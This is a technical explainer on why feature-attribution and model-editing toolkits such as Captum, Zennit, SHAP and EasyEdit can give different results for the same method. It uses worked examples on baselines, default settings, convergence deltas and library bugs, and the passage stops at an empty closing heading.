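# Comparability of Results from Feature-Attribution and Model-Editing Toolkits

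## What do these toolkits do, and what would make their results comparable?

Feature attribution and model editing are both applied to trained machine-learning models. Feature attribution scores each part of an input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by how much it contributed to the model's output. Model editing changes the model itself so that it gives a new answer on one chosen fact and otherwise behaves as before. For either task, researchers usually use a toolkit, which is a software library that implements the methods, the metrics that score them, or both. They then publish the numbers it returns.

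Whether two such numbers from different papers can be meaningfully compared depends on details that aren't specified by the method's name: the code that implements the method, the default settings (the values a library uses when the user gives none), and the metric used to score the result.

### Feature attribution

The model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ outputs 1 at the input (1, 1). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses this model to show that we can't say how much of the output belongs to each feature until someone picks a baseline, the reference input that stands for the absence of features. A baseline of (0, 0) correctly gives each feature 1/2, and a baseline of (1, 0) just as correctly gives the second feature everything, because it is the only one that changes between baseline and input.

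Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced the method behind those figures, Integrated Gradients (IG). A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one feature changes. IG averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, then multiplies by the distance the feature moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

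Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the product model with a zero baseline, the gradient for either feature at point $\alpha$ is $\alpha$, and its integral is 1/2.

The gradient at the input can make an important feature look almost irrelevant. Sarpong and Commey give the example of $f(x)=1-e^{-5x}$, which rises by about 0.993 between 0 and 1 but has flattened by the time it reaches 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. IG's integral recovers the whole 0.993 because IG satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$.

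The Shapley value is older and comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and average over all possible orders. With $d$ features in a set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the output when only the features in $S$ are present (counted from the output with none present):

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

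The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In the product model with a zero baseline, a feature adds 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so each averages 1/2, the same as under IG.

That agreement is partly luck. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. They show that IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ while the Shapley value splits it evenly, and they call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. So an IG score in one paper and a Shapley value in another can disagree even when both are computed correctly.

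The Shapley formula also leaves open how $v$ handles an absent feature. A program can replace the feature with reference values (the interventional version) or average the output over the values that usually occur with the features still present (the conditional version). Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions coincide only when the features are independent. The formula needs $2^d$ evaluations of $v$, which is generally infeasible beyond about twenty features, so software often estimates the result by sampling, and the estimates vary slightly from run to run.

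### Model editing

The sample code in EasyEdit's *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, the developers' guide to an editing toolkit, includes the question "What university did Watts Humphrey attend?" The edit replaces the answer "Illinois Institute of Technology" with "University of Michigan". Write $f$ for the model before the edit and $f^*$ for the model after it. Three scores are usual:

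- **Reliability** is the share of edits for which $f^*(p)=t$, where $p$ is the edited prompt and $t$ the new answer.
- **Generalization** is the share of paraphrases $p'$ for which $f^*(p')=t$. "Where did Watts Humphrey study?" would do.
- **Locality** is the share of unrelated prompts $q$ for which $f^*(q)=f(q)$. The guide's examples include "Larry Bird is a professional", which should still continue with "basketball".

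Whether a model's output equals the correct answer can depend on how the evaluator runs the test. In autoregressive decoding, the model writes its answer freely, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones it has already written. In teacher forcing, the evaluator supplies the correct answer's earlier tokens and checks only whether the model predicts the next one, which looks like an easier test. The evaluator must also choose between single editing, which applies each edit to a fresh copy of the model, and sequential editing, which accumulates edits in the same copy. In EasyEdit, a single true-or-false argument controls this second choice.

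### The toolkits

*Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) describes a general attribution library from Facebook AI for models written in PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks. The library provides IG, several Shapley estimators and many other methods through a shared interface. It also includes two metrics, infidelity (explained below) and maximum sensitivity, which measures how much an attribution changes when the input changes slightly.

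SHAP is both a family of methods and a library that computes them, and "the SHAP value" of a feature can mean more than one quantity. KernelSHAP treats the model as a black box and estimates Shapley values by a weighted regression on masked inputs. TreeSHAP computes them exactly for models built from decision trees, but it can use either of two definitions of a feature's absence, which give different attributions when features are correlated.

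Zennit has a narrower purpose. Anders, Neumann and colleagues, who describe it in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021), built it mainly for Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network under rules that differ by type of layer. They judged that Captum lacked those layer-specific rules. Zennit also includes IG as one of the "simpler" methods.

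Quantus scores attributions. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) counts 36 metrics in it, the most of the six toolkits reviewed. The paper also counts 26 attribution methods in Quantus, all of them wrappers around code from Captum, Zennit and tf-explain.

*EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) provides a single interface to many model-editing methods, including ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which writes a fact into one weight matrix with a rank-one update. The library both makes the edits and scores them. Its successor, *EasyEdit2* (Xu, 2025), instead steers a model while it is running, without retraining.

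### One number, from paper to score

The 1/2 that IG gives to $x_1$ in the product model comes from an integral, which toolkits approximate with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues propose averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points, the last of them at the input. They found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and they tell developers to check the attributions' total against completeness and raise $m$ if the two don't match closely enough. For the product model, the sum is $(m+1)/(2m)$, which gives 0.525 at 20 steps and 0.51 at 50.

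Captum differs from the paper here. According to its *Integrated Gradients* page, Captum defaults to a zero baseline and 50 steps of Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a rule that spaces its points unevenly and weights them so that the sum is exact for polynomials up to a high degree. With these defaults, it returns 0.5. It can also return the convergence delta, the amount by which the attributions miss completeness. Xplique, another attribution toolkit, uses a trapezoidal rule according to its own *Integrated Gradients* page, and this happens to give 0.5 as well.

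According to Zennit's *Using Attributors* page, the user can supply a function that weights the model's output before the gradient calculation, and the default is the identity. For a model with one output, this default multiplies each gradient by the output at that point. In the product model, the integral of $\alpha$ becomes the integral of $\alpha^3$, which changes the result from 1/2 to 1/4. A user who passes a weight of one gets 1/2 again, apart from the step error. This choice matters more than the number of IG steps, which is 20 by default in an older edition of the Zennit reference.

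Coding errors can also change the results. Christopher Potts's notebook explaining IG includes a toy version with a misplaced bracket, so the code adds the step fraction to the baseline before multiplying, whereas the formula multiplies first. The two versions give the same result when the baseline is zero. With a baseline of (1, 0) and the rest of the formula intact, the error changes the correct attribution of (0, 1) to (0, 0). A completeness check would catch this because the attributions should sum to 1, but a test that used only zero baselines would miss it.

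Suppose the attribution survives all that and goes to a metric. Infidelity asks how well the attributions $\phi$ predict what happens when someone perturbs the input by an amount $I$:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower scores are better. In the product model, the result depends entirely on which perturbations are chosen. The table shows the formula's results for three versions of the same IG attribution.

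| How the integral was approximated | Attribution to each feature | Infidelity, setting one feature to zero | Infidelity, setting both to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Legendre, 50 steps | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.0000 |
| Even steps, 50 | 0.510 | 0.2401 | 0.0004 |
| Even steps, 20 | 0.525 | 0.2256 | 0.0025 |

The crudest approximation gets the best score in one column and the worst in the other. This toy example isn't evidence that real scores flip so easily, but it shows that the label "infidelity" doesn't fully specify what a score measures unless the perturbations are also stated.

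Editing scores produced with EasyEdit may also not be comparable, because they can depend on the toolkit's settings and version, and on the hardware. EasyEdit has a separate settings file for each combination of method and model, so the defaults for ROME on one model need not match those on another. Its developers warn that results may fluctuate slightly with the transformers library version and GPU type. In January 2024 they also reported fixing bugs in how the toolkit evaluated MEND, another editing method, with a slight effect on its performance.

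### Three grades of comparability

Results from two toolkits can match at three levels. The strictest is **same values**, where both toolkits return the same numbers, up to the error expected from rounding, sampling or a finite number of steps. The next is **same ranking**, where the numbers differ but the order of the features, or of the competing methods, does not. The loosest is **same conclusion**, where any claim the researcher based on the first toolkit's output would still hold given the second's.

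The grade a study needs depends on its claim. Sundararajan and colleagues used IG on a network that classifies questions and found that "how many" indicates a numeric answer. That finding requires only that the phrase stay near the top of the list. They also reported that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of a chemistry model's prediction, a claim that depends on the attribution values themselves.

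The grades are not perfectly nested. Rounding alone can swap the ranks of two features with nearly equal scores, and two very different rankings can both support a modest conclusion such as "the model uses more than one feature". Still, a disagreement in ranking is usually serious, and Peter and colleagues found one between Captum's and Zennit's implementations of IG.

How much agreement shows also depends on whether the toolkits share code. Rerunning the same code tests whether a number is stable across machines, versions and random seeds, while reimplementing a method from its published description tests whether the description was enough to fix the number. If Quantus wraps Captum to get its IG attributions, a match between the two is a rerun, and a mistake in Captum would affect both results. A match between Captum and Zennit would be better evidence because they have separate code for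 IG.

Some papers report enough to attempt a reimplementation. *CardioLoom* (2026), on a model that reads electrocardiograms, specifies an all-zero baseline, 128-point Gauss–Legendre quadrature and the exact formula for its completeness check. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies that covers the baseline, the number of steps and the random seeds. The checklist omits the name and version of the library, which seems an oversight given how much depends on the library.

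### What "implementation invariance" means

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* page lists implementation invariance as one of two cornerstones of IG. This property does not guarantee that every implementation of IG gives the same result, though a user could reasonably read the term that way.

The implementation in question is the network's. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if they give equal outputs for all inputs, however differently they are built, and the axiom requires a method to give both the same attributions. Their example is a pair of small networks:

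$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The two expressions always give the same output, and at the input (3, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives attributions of 3/2 and −1/2 for both. LRP and DeepLIFT (a related method that also works backwards through the layers) give different attributions for the two networks, so they break the axiom. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also rules out dependence on "any particular way" the network's function is "coded up".

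The axiom concerns one attribution method applied to different networks, so it doesn't guarantee that two toolkits' code for the same method will agree on a single network. For example, the 20-step sum and the Gauss–Legendre sum both satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function's gradients, yet they return 0.525 and 0.5.

LRP breaks the axiom, so its scores can depend on how a network is built. Before applying LRP, Zennit can temporarily rewrite a network, for instance by merging a normalization layer into the layer next to it. This doesn't change the network's outputs, but it can change the LRP scores, so two libraries with identical LRP rules can return different scores if they prepare the same network differently.

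## Do two libraries running the same attribution method return the same attributions?

Two libraries running the same attribution method often return the same attributions, but in at least one case two toolkits with matching settings produced rankings that had almost nothing in common. Peter and colleagues ran five attribution methods through more than one toolkit and got identical results for all of them except Integrated Gradients.

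### Integrated Gradients on an ECG classifier

The model in that test was a convolutional network that detects right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical conduction, from electrocardiograms (ECGs). Peter and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of affected and healthy records from PTB-XL, a public ECG collection, and it classified 96.98% of test records correctly. They computed IG twice for each of 443 test records, once with TSInterpret, a time-series toolkit that calls Captum's IG code, and once with SIGN-XAI-2, which uses Zennit. Both runs used an all-zero baseline and 50 steps.

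The comparison used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The mean over the 443 records was −0.14, with a median of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.11. No record reached 0.5. A point's rank under one toolkit is therefore almost useless for predicting its rank under the other, and the weak relationship between the two is negative on average.

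They also took the top 5% of points from each result and divided the number of points on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.26, which means the two lists shared about 41% of their points. Two random lists of that length would share about 5%. The toolkits' results therefore agree somewhat on which points matter most, even though their full rankings don't agree at all.

The choice of toolkit could also change a study's conclusion. Cardiologists look for an "M"-shaped pattern in one of the ECG's twelve channels as a sign of right bundle branch block. In Peter and colleagues' example, only the Zennit-based result highlights the "M". A researcher who saw that result might report that the network had learned the clinical sign, while one who saw the Captum-based result might report that it hadn't.

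(The figure of 443 is a little odd. The paper describes a test set of a tenth of 3,316 records, which is about 332, and no whole number of correct answers out of 443 rounds to 96.98%. The accuracy and the correlations probably come from different sets of records, though it's hard to see how that would make the correlations negative.)

The four methods that agreed were Saliency, which is the gradient at the input; Occlusion and Feature Ablation, which remove parts of the input and record how the output changes; and Deconvolution, which alters the backward pass through the network. The paper lists no Feature Ablation for SIGN-XAI-2 and no Deconvolution for TSInterpret, so the agreements on those two methods must come from other pairs of toolkits. SIGN-XAI-2 and TSInterpret both have Saliency and Occlusion, and their exact match on these methods makes it unlikely that they were explaining different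 outputs or reading the records differently.

Peter and colleagues tested one network and one type of data, and they state that their results don't establish how common such disagreements are.

### Possible causes

The paper does not explain the disagreement, but Captum's source code suggests a possible cause. By default, Captum multiplies the averaged gradients by the difference between input and baseline, which is the last step of the IG formula. Users can turn this step off with the `multiply_by_inputs` argument and get the averaged gradients alone. innsight, an attribution library for R, has a similar switch called `times_input`. Results labeled IG can therefore be either of two different quantities.

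The documentation for Zennit describes its IG result as "the path integral of the gradients" and doesn't mention a multiplication. If the code computes only that, Peter and colleagues compared full IG from Captum with averaged gradients from Zennit. But the phrase could also be a loose description of the full calculation.

The multiplication can change the attributions substantially. For example, for $f(a,b)=3a+b$ at the input (−1, 2) with a zero baseline, the gradients are 3 and 1 everywhere, so averaging them along the path still gives 3 and 1. Multiplying them by the inputs gives −3 and 2.

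| | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Sum | Higher-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged gradients | 3 | 1 | 4 | $a$ |
| Full IG | −3 | 2 | −1 | $b$ |

The output goes from 0 at the baseline to −1 at the input, so only full IG satisfies completeness. The averaged gradients aren't meaningless. They correctly indicate that the output would rise if $a$ rose. But $a$ has moved down from the baseline, so its actual contribution is negative, and the ranking of the two features reverses. (If we ranked by absolute size instead, $a$ would come first both times.)

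The ranking reverses because $a$ is negative. Many test cases would not reveal a missing multiplication. In the model $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), each feature moves from 0 to 1, and multiplying by 1 has no effect. With image pixels between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, the multiplication can change the size of a score but not its sign. ECG voltages swing above and below zero, so this kind of difference is more likely to show up in an ECG classifier.

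In a crude model, every point of an ECG has the same absolute voltage, 57% of the voltages are negative, and the averaged gradients are symmetric around zero and unrelated to the sign of the voltage. Multiplying by the input would then flip the sign of 57% of the scores and leave the sign of the other 43% unchanged. The Spearman correlation between the scores with and without this multiplication would be 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14. The two top-5% lists would share 43% of their points, close to the 41% that Peter and colleagues found.

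This isn't strong evidence, because the model uses 57% to reproduce the correlation, and real voltages vary a lot in size, which should weaken the agreement further. But it shows that one missing multiplication is enough to produce roughly this kind of disagreement. The hypothesis also fits the results for the other four methods, since none of them ends with a multiplication that one library could include and another leave out.

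There are other candidates:

- **TSInterpret's defaults.** Its developer's documentation, FZI Forschungszentrum Informatik's *TSR*, lists two options that are on by default. One normalizes the scores. The other applies temporal saliency rescaling, which masks time points and channels to get a separate score for each, then multiplies the two. A user who set only the baseline and the number of steps would get rescaled IG. The same defaults apply to Saliency, though, and Saliency matched exactly. This explanation works only if the researchers changed the settings between methods.
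- **The version of SIGN-XAI-2.** The package page for version 0.15.10, SIGN-XAI-2's *SIGNed XAI for Image and Time Series Models*, doesn't list IG among the supported methods, and its sample code calls Zennit directly. Older documentation, SignXAI's *PyTorch Implementation*, describes a separate IG class with a zero baseline and 50 steps. Peter and colleagues don't give a version number, so their "Zennit" scores could have come from Zennit's own IG class or from the wrapper's.
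- **Zennit's output weighting.** Zennit's default of weighting each gradient by the model's output would turn the averaged gradients of (3, 1) in the example above into about (−1.5, −0.5), because the output is negative all the way along. As the only cause, it would reverse the whole ranking for some records and leave it mostly intact for others. The correlations would then be widely spread, and a standard deviation of 0.11 is too narrow for that.

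A difference in how the two libraries approximate the integral is a much less likely cause. With 50 steps on the same path, it should change the scores slightly without scrambling their order.

Anyone with both libraries installed could test the main hypothesis on $3a+b$ in a few lines of code. With the output weight set to one, Zennit would return about (−3, 2) if it multiplies by the input and (3, 1) if it doesn't. For the ECGs, they could multiply Zennit's scores by the signal and check whether the correlation with Captum's rises to nearly 1.

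If the multiplication turns out to be missing, the result that highlights the "M" isn't IG as originally defined. A toolkit can produce the clinically expected pattern even if its calculation is wrong.

### DeepLIFT/SHAP on a DNA model

The same thing happened with DeepLIFT/SHAP, and in this case the cause is known. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* compares Captum's version of the method with the one in tangermeme, a toolkit for models that take DNA sequences as input. It was written by tangermeme's developer, who has an interest in the outcome and argues for the toolkit's safeguards, but it includes the code and the printed results.

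DeepLIFT compares an input with a reference, which plays the same role as a baseline. It works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation, but at non-linear layers it replaces the gradient with the change in the layer's output divided by the change in its input. Suppose a ReLU receives −2 for the reference and 2 for the actual input. Its input rises by 4 and its output by 2, so DeepLIFT uses a multiplier of 0.5. Multiplying this by the input change gives 2, which matches the change in output. The ordinary gradient at 2 is 1, which would give 4. DeepLIFT/SHAP repeats the calculation for several references and averages the results.

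Captum's DeepLIFT implements only the Rescale rule. The original DeepLIFT paper also describes a RevealCancel rule, so another library's DeepLIFT may calculate attributions differently.

A library can make the substitution only at layers it recognizes as non-linear. Linear layers don't need it, because their gradient already equals the ratio. Libraries usually identify non-linear layers with a dictionary of layer types, and registering a layer means adding it to that dictionary. If a non-linear layer isn't in the dictionary, the library treats it as linear and uses the ordinary gradient. The program still runs to the end, but the attributions are wrong.

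The test model was a BPNet, a type of convolutional network, trained to predict where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. It takes 2,114 base pairs as input and has two outputs. The count head predicts the total number of sequencing reads in a region on a log scale, and the profile head predicts how those reads are distributed over 1,000 positions. The developer generated a random sequence, put the strong GATA2 motif AGATAAG in the middle, and gave both libraries the same 20 shuffled copies as references.

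The two libraries' attributions for the count head were identical on a scatterplot, and the convergence deltas in both were around $10^{-7}$, which is no more than rounding error.

An attribution can explain only one number at a time, and the profile head produces 1,000, so the developer multiplied each position's raw score by its predicted probability and added up the results. The multiplication is non-linear because the probabilities depend on the scores. It happens in a custom layer that neither library had in its dictionary.

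tangermeme returned attributions along with a warning that the convergence deltas were too high. They ranged from 0.66 to 1.40. Captum returned what looked like the same attributions with no indication that anything was wrong.

The developer first registered the layer's whole calculation, which turns 1,000 scores into one number. The program stopped with an error because the ratio rule requires a layer's output to have the same shape as its input. Registering only the multiplication worked, since the final sum is linear. tangermeme's deltas then fell below $10^{-6}$. In Captum, the developer found no way to register a layer except by modifying a dictionary deep inside the library. After that change, Captum's deltas were also near zero, and the two libraries agreed again.

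The two libraries gave the same results, including the same wrong results, whenever their dictionaries listed the same non-linear layers. Although their code is separate, their agreement was weak evidence of correctness because both relied on these dictionaries and neither dictionary contained the layer.

The wrong attributions looked reasonable. For the strong motif, they highlighted the same letters as the corrected ones, but with scores that were much too high. The developer then tried a weaker motif, GATAA, which lacks the flanking letters. Before registration, the attributions still picked it out, with deltas between 0.61 and 1.06. After registration, the motif disappeared from them. The model's predicted profile supports the corrected version, since it had clear peaks around the strong motif and hardly any around the weak one. A biologist who saw only the uncorrected attributions could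 have concluded that the model predicts much stronger binding at GATAA than it does.

This evidence comes from one model and one sequence per motif, so we can't estimate from it how many published attributions have the problem. The developer thinks the lack of warnings has "almost certainly" led users to wrong attributions, which seems plausible because custom layers are easy to write.

### Captum since that comparison

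Captum has since changed. In its source code as of June 2026, DeepLIFT still has its dictionary of layers, but it also intercepts many common operations wherever they occur in the network, including multiplication, division, exponentials and softmax. When both factors of a product change, DeepLIFT splits the change in the output symmetrically between them, which matches the Shapley value for two factors.

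The unregistered multiplication in the BPNet example is one of these operations, so current Captum should handle that example correctly without modification. This prediction is based on the code, not a rerun. If it's right, the same script can return different attributions under older and newer versions of Captum, and "we used Captum's DeepLIFT/SHAP" doesn't identify the calculation without a version number.

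Operations that aren't on the list, such as logarithms and square roots, still get the ordinary gradient. Captum calculates convergence deltas only on request and doesn't warn when they are large. The only warning it prints on each run is about the temporary changes it makes to the network, and this appears whether or not the attributions are correct.

Zennit also depends on recognizing layers when it modifies gradients, as it does for LRP. According to SIGN-XAI2's *Getting started* page, Zennit works only on models made entirely of PyTorch modules, including the activation functions.

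### Using the convergence delta as a check

The convergence delta is useful because it doesn't require a second library. In the $3a+b$ example, the averaged gradients sum to 4 but the output changed by −1, so they miss completeness by 5. Peter and colleagues don't report convergence deltas for their ECG results. If they did, we could probably tell which of the two toolkits had returned full IG, as long as TSInterpret's normalization and rescaling were off. Either of those would also break completeness.

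But a high delta can be a false alarm. DNA models usually represent each position as four numbers, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. Putting in one letter means taking out another, and genomics researchers often correct the scores to account for this. The corrected scores no longer satisfy completeness, even if the original scores were correct. Captum calculates the delta after applying the user's correction. On the count head, where its attributions were correct, it reported absolute deltas between 2.3 and 3.8. When the developer left out the correction, the deltas dropped to around $10^{-7}$. tangermeme avoids the problem by calculating the delta before it corrects the scores.

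The deltas are also hard to calculate from Captum's output, because Captum averages over all the references before it returns anything, while the check applies to each reference separately. The developer got around this by supplying 20 copies of the same reference, which works as a test but loses the benefit of using different references.

The delta checks only the total, so a low delta doesn't guarantee correct attributions. For $3a+b$, the correct scores are −3 and 2, but a program that swapped them would also have a delta of zero. Two libraries could also both satisfy completeness but divide the total differently, as IG and the Shapley value sometimes do.

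In practice, the delta is never exactly zero, so users need to know how large a delta is normal. The developer ran the count head on a CPU and on a GPU, at two levels of numerical precision. The unregistered profile head is included for comparison.

| Calculation | Convergence deltas |
|---|---|
| Count head, CPU, 32-bit | up to $1.8\times10^{-7}$ |
| Count head, GPU, 32-bit | $4.6\times10^{-6}$ to $9.5\times10^{-5}$ |
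| Count head, CPU or GPU, 64-bit | up to $4.4\times10^{-16}$ |
| Profile head with unregistered layer, CPU, 32-bit | 0.66 to 1.40 |

The GPU's deltas are a few hundred times larger than the CPU's, probably because a GPU sums long lists of numbers in a different order and so accumulates different rounding errors. The developer saw no systematic difference between the attributions themselves. Even the largest GPU delta is thousands of times smaller than the deltas from the unregistered layer, so hardware is unlikely to explain a large disagreement between two libraries.

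The developer's rule of thumb is that rounding usually produces deltas of 0.001 or less, while an unregistered layer routinely produces deltas above 0.01. These thresholds are in the units of the model's output, so a user would need to adjust them for a model whose outputs run into the thousands. In doubtful cases, a user can repeat the calculation in 64-bit precision, which takes longer. This will almost eliminate a delta caused by rounding but leave one caused by an unregistered layer about the same.

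## How much do default settings change an attribution?

Two correctly implemented libraries can return different attributions for the same model and input. Names like "Integrated Gradients" and "SHAP value" each cover several quantities, and a library's default settings determine which one it computes. Depending on the setting, the effect can be as small as a rounding error or large enough to change which feature ranks first.

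### The baseline in Integrated Gradients

Libraries mostly agree on the zero baseline. It is the default in Captum and, according to PnPXAI's *IntegratedGradients* page, in PnPXAI, another toolkit for PyTorch models. Xplique's sample code uses it too. The number of steps varies more, but it affects only the accuracy of the integral. PnPXAI takes 20 steps, while Captum takes 50, as does Alibi, according to Seldon's *IntegratedGradients* page.

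The shared default can still give different attributions, because zero means different things in different datasets. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trained a network on data from a known formula:

$$Y=X_1+X_2+X_3^2+X_4+\varepsilon$$

The features have means of 0, 2, 0.5 and 0.4, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. They ran IG on 1,000 test inputs, once with a zero baseline and once with the feature means as the baseline, and the attributions to $X_2$, $X_3$ and $X_4$ shifted. For a model that had learned the formula perfectly, the attributions at the input (1, 2, 1, 0) would be:

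| Baseline | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Feature means | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.4 | 1.35 |

$X_2$ is the most important feature with the zero baseline but contributes nothing with the mean baseline. $X_4$ contributes nothing with the zero baseline but has a negative attribution with the mean baseline. Both rows satisfy completeness. The zero baseline measures each feature's total contribution, while the mean baseline measures its contribution relative to an average input.

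A user can switch between these rows without changing any settings in the attribution library. If a researcher subtracts each feature's mean before training, as is common, the new mean is zero, so the default baseline of zero gives the second row. For images, the same step changes the default baseline from black to the average color. This changes the scores because IG multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline, so under a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on it.

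When a toolkit supplies a default baseline, researchers can easily forget that the baseline is a choice. *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* says that users need to choose it carefully, and lists black images, white images and the average of the two as common choices. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) also treats the baseline as a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher has to choose.

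### Propagation rules in layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP has no baseline setting, but its simplest rule, LRP-0, implicitly uses a baseline of zero. Koenen and Wright note that in networks with only ReLU activations, LRP-0 gives the same scores as multiplying the gradient by the input. Other LRP rules divide the output score differently as it passes back through each layer.

Suppose a unit in the network receives +3 from input $a$ and −1 from input $b$, has no bias term, and passes on their sum of 2. LRP-0 divides the 2 in proportion to each input's contribution. The ε rule adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, which absorbs some of the score. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately, weighting them by α and β, which must sum to 1.

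| Rule | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.8 | 1.6 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = −1 | 4 | −2 | 2 |

(An ε of 0.5 is much larger than anyone would normally use. It makes the absorbed score visible.)

Setting α = 1 removes all evidence against the output, so a heatmap made with this setting can't show that any part of the input counted against the prediction. Koenen and Wright saw this in their regression network, where every negative score became zero. Researchers can also use different rules in different layers, so a paper that reports only "LRP" leaves the calculation largely unspecified.

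### Two ways to remove a feature in SHAP

The SHAP library can remove features in either of the two ways described earlier. SHAP's *Math behind LinearExplainer with correlation feature perturbation* gives the value of a set $S$ of known features as $E[f(x)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$ for the interventional version and $E[f(x)\mid X_S=x_S]$ for the conditional one. The "do" means the known features are set from outside, so their values are not evidence about the missing features, as they are in the conditional version.

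Let the model be $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, and let $x_2$ always be a copy of $x_1$ in the data. Both have a mean of 0, and both equal 2 for the input we want to explain. The expected output then depends on which features are known:

| Known features | Correlation broken (interventional) | Correlation kept (conditional) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

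If the correlation is broken, $x_1$ adds 2 whether it comes first or second and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the attributions are (2, 0). If the correlation is kept, whichever feature comes first adds 2, because it also reveals the other's value, and the one that comes second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives attributions of (1, 1).

According to SHAP's documentation, the interventional value for a linear model is the coefficient times the feature's value minus its mean, written as coefficient × (value − mean). This also gives (2, 0) here. Both (2, 0) and (1, 1) sum to 2, so either passes a completeness check. Each correctly answers a different question, so if two libraries returned different pairs, that wouldn't indicate an error in either one.

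SHAP's developers call the interventional version "true to the model" because it gives credit only to features the model uses. If $x_2$ were an applicant's postcode, a bank could truthfully report that changing the postcode alone would not change the decision. The conditional version would give the postcode half the credit even though the model does not use it.

They call the conditional version "true to the data" because it respects the correlations among features. To get (2, 0), the program has to evaluate inputs such as $x_1=0$ with $x_2=2$, which never occur. That does no harm in this example, but a complex model may behave erratically on inputs unlike anything in its training data, and that behavior would affect the attributions.

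The models $f=x_1$, $f=x_2$ and $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$ give the same outputs on every input that occurs, so training could just as well have produced any of them. Their interventional attributions are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) respectively, while their conditional attributions are all (1, 1). Someone debugging the model needs to see that difference, but someone looking for a disease's risk factors probably doesn't want the answer to depend on which equivalent model training happened to find.

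Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the application, whereas earlier work preferred one version in general. The example above supports their view. Toolkit developers set defaults without knowing the application, though, so users have to check which version they got.

### Defaults for tree models

For models built from decision trees, SHAP's default depends on whether the user supplies background data, a set of examples whose values replace the missing features. With background data, SHAP uses the interventional version. Without it, SHAP uses a "tree path dependent" version, which follows both branches when a split uses a missing feature and weights them by how many training examples went each way. SHAP's developers introduced this automatic choice in version 0.47. The shapiq library, which also computes Shapley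 values, defaults to the path-dependent version and has a separate setting for the interventional one.

The path-dependent version isn't the same as the conditional version, and a small example shows how much it can matter. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are yes-or-no features, each is "yes" half the time, and they agree in 90% of cases. A tree checks $x_1$ first and then, if it is "yes", checks $x_2$. It outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. For an input where both are "yes", the attributions are:

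| Version | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Conditional | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| Path-dependent | 0.475 | 0.075 |

The path-dependent version makes $x_1$ look six times as important as $x_2$ only because the tree splits on $x_1$ first. A tree that split on $x_2$ first would give the same output for every input, but its path-dependent attributions would be swapped, which violates implementation invariance. A SHAP user can get either the first or the last row of the table depending on whether they passed one optional argument.

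By default, SHAP explains a tree model's raw output, which is log-odds for an XGBoost classifier but a probability for a scikit-learn random forest. The two models' attributions are therefore in different units unless the user changes the setting.

In *Comparing Explanations of Molecular Machine Learning Models Generated with Different Methods*, Lamens and Bajorath (2025) also found "only little agreement" between a model-agnostic and a model-specific way of calculating Shapley values when they used both to explain accurate predictions of compounds' activity. The disagreement could come from different ways of removing features or from sampling error.

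### Background data and samples

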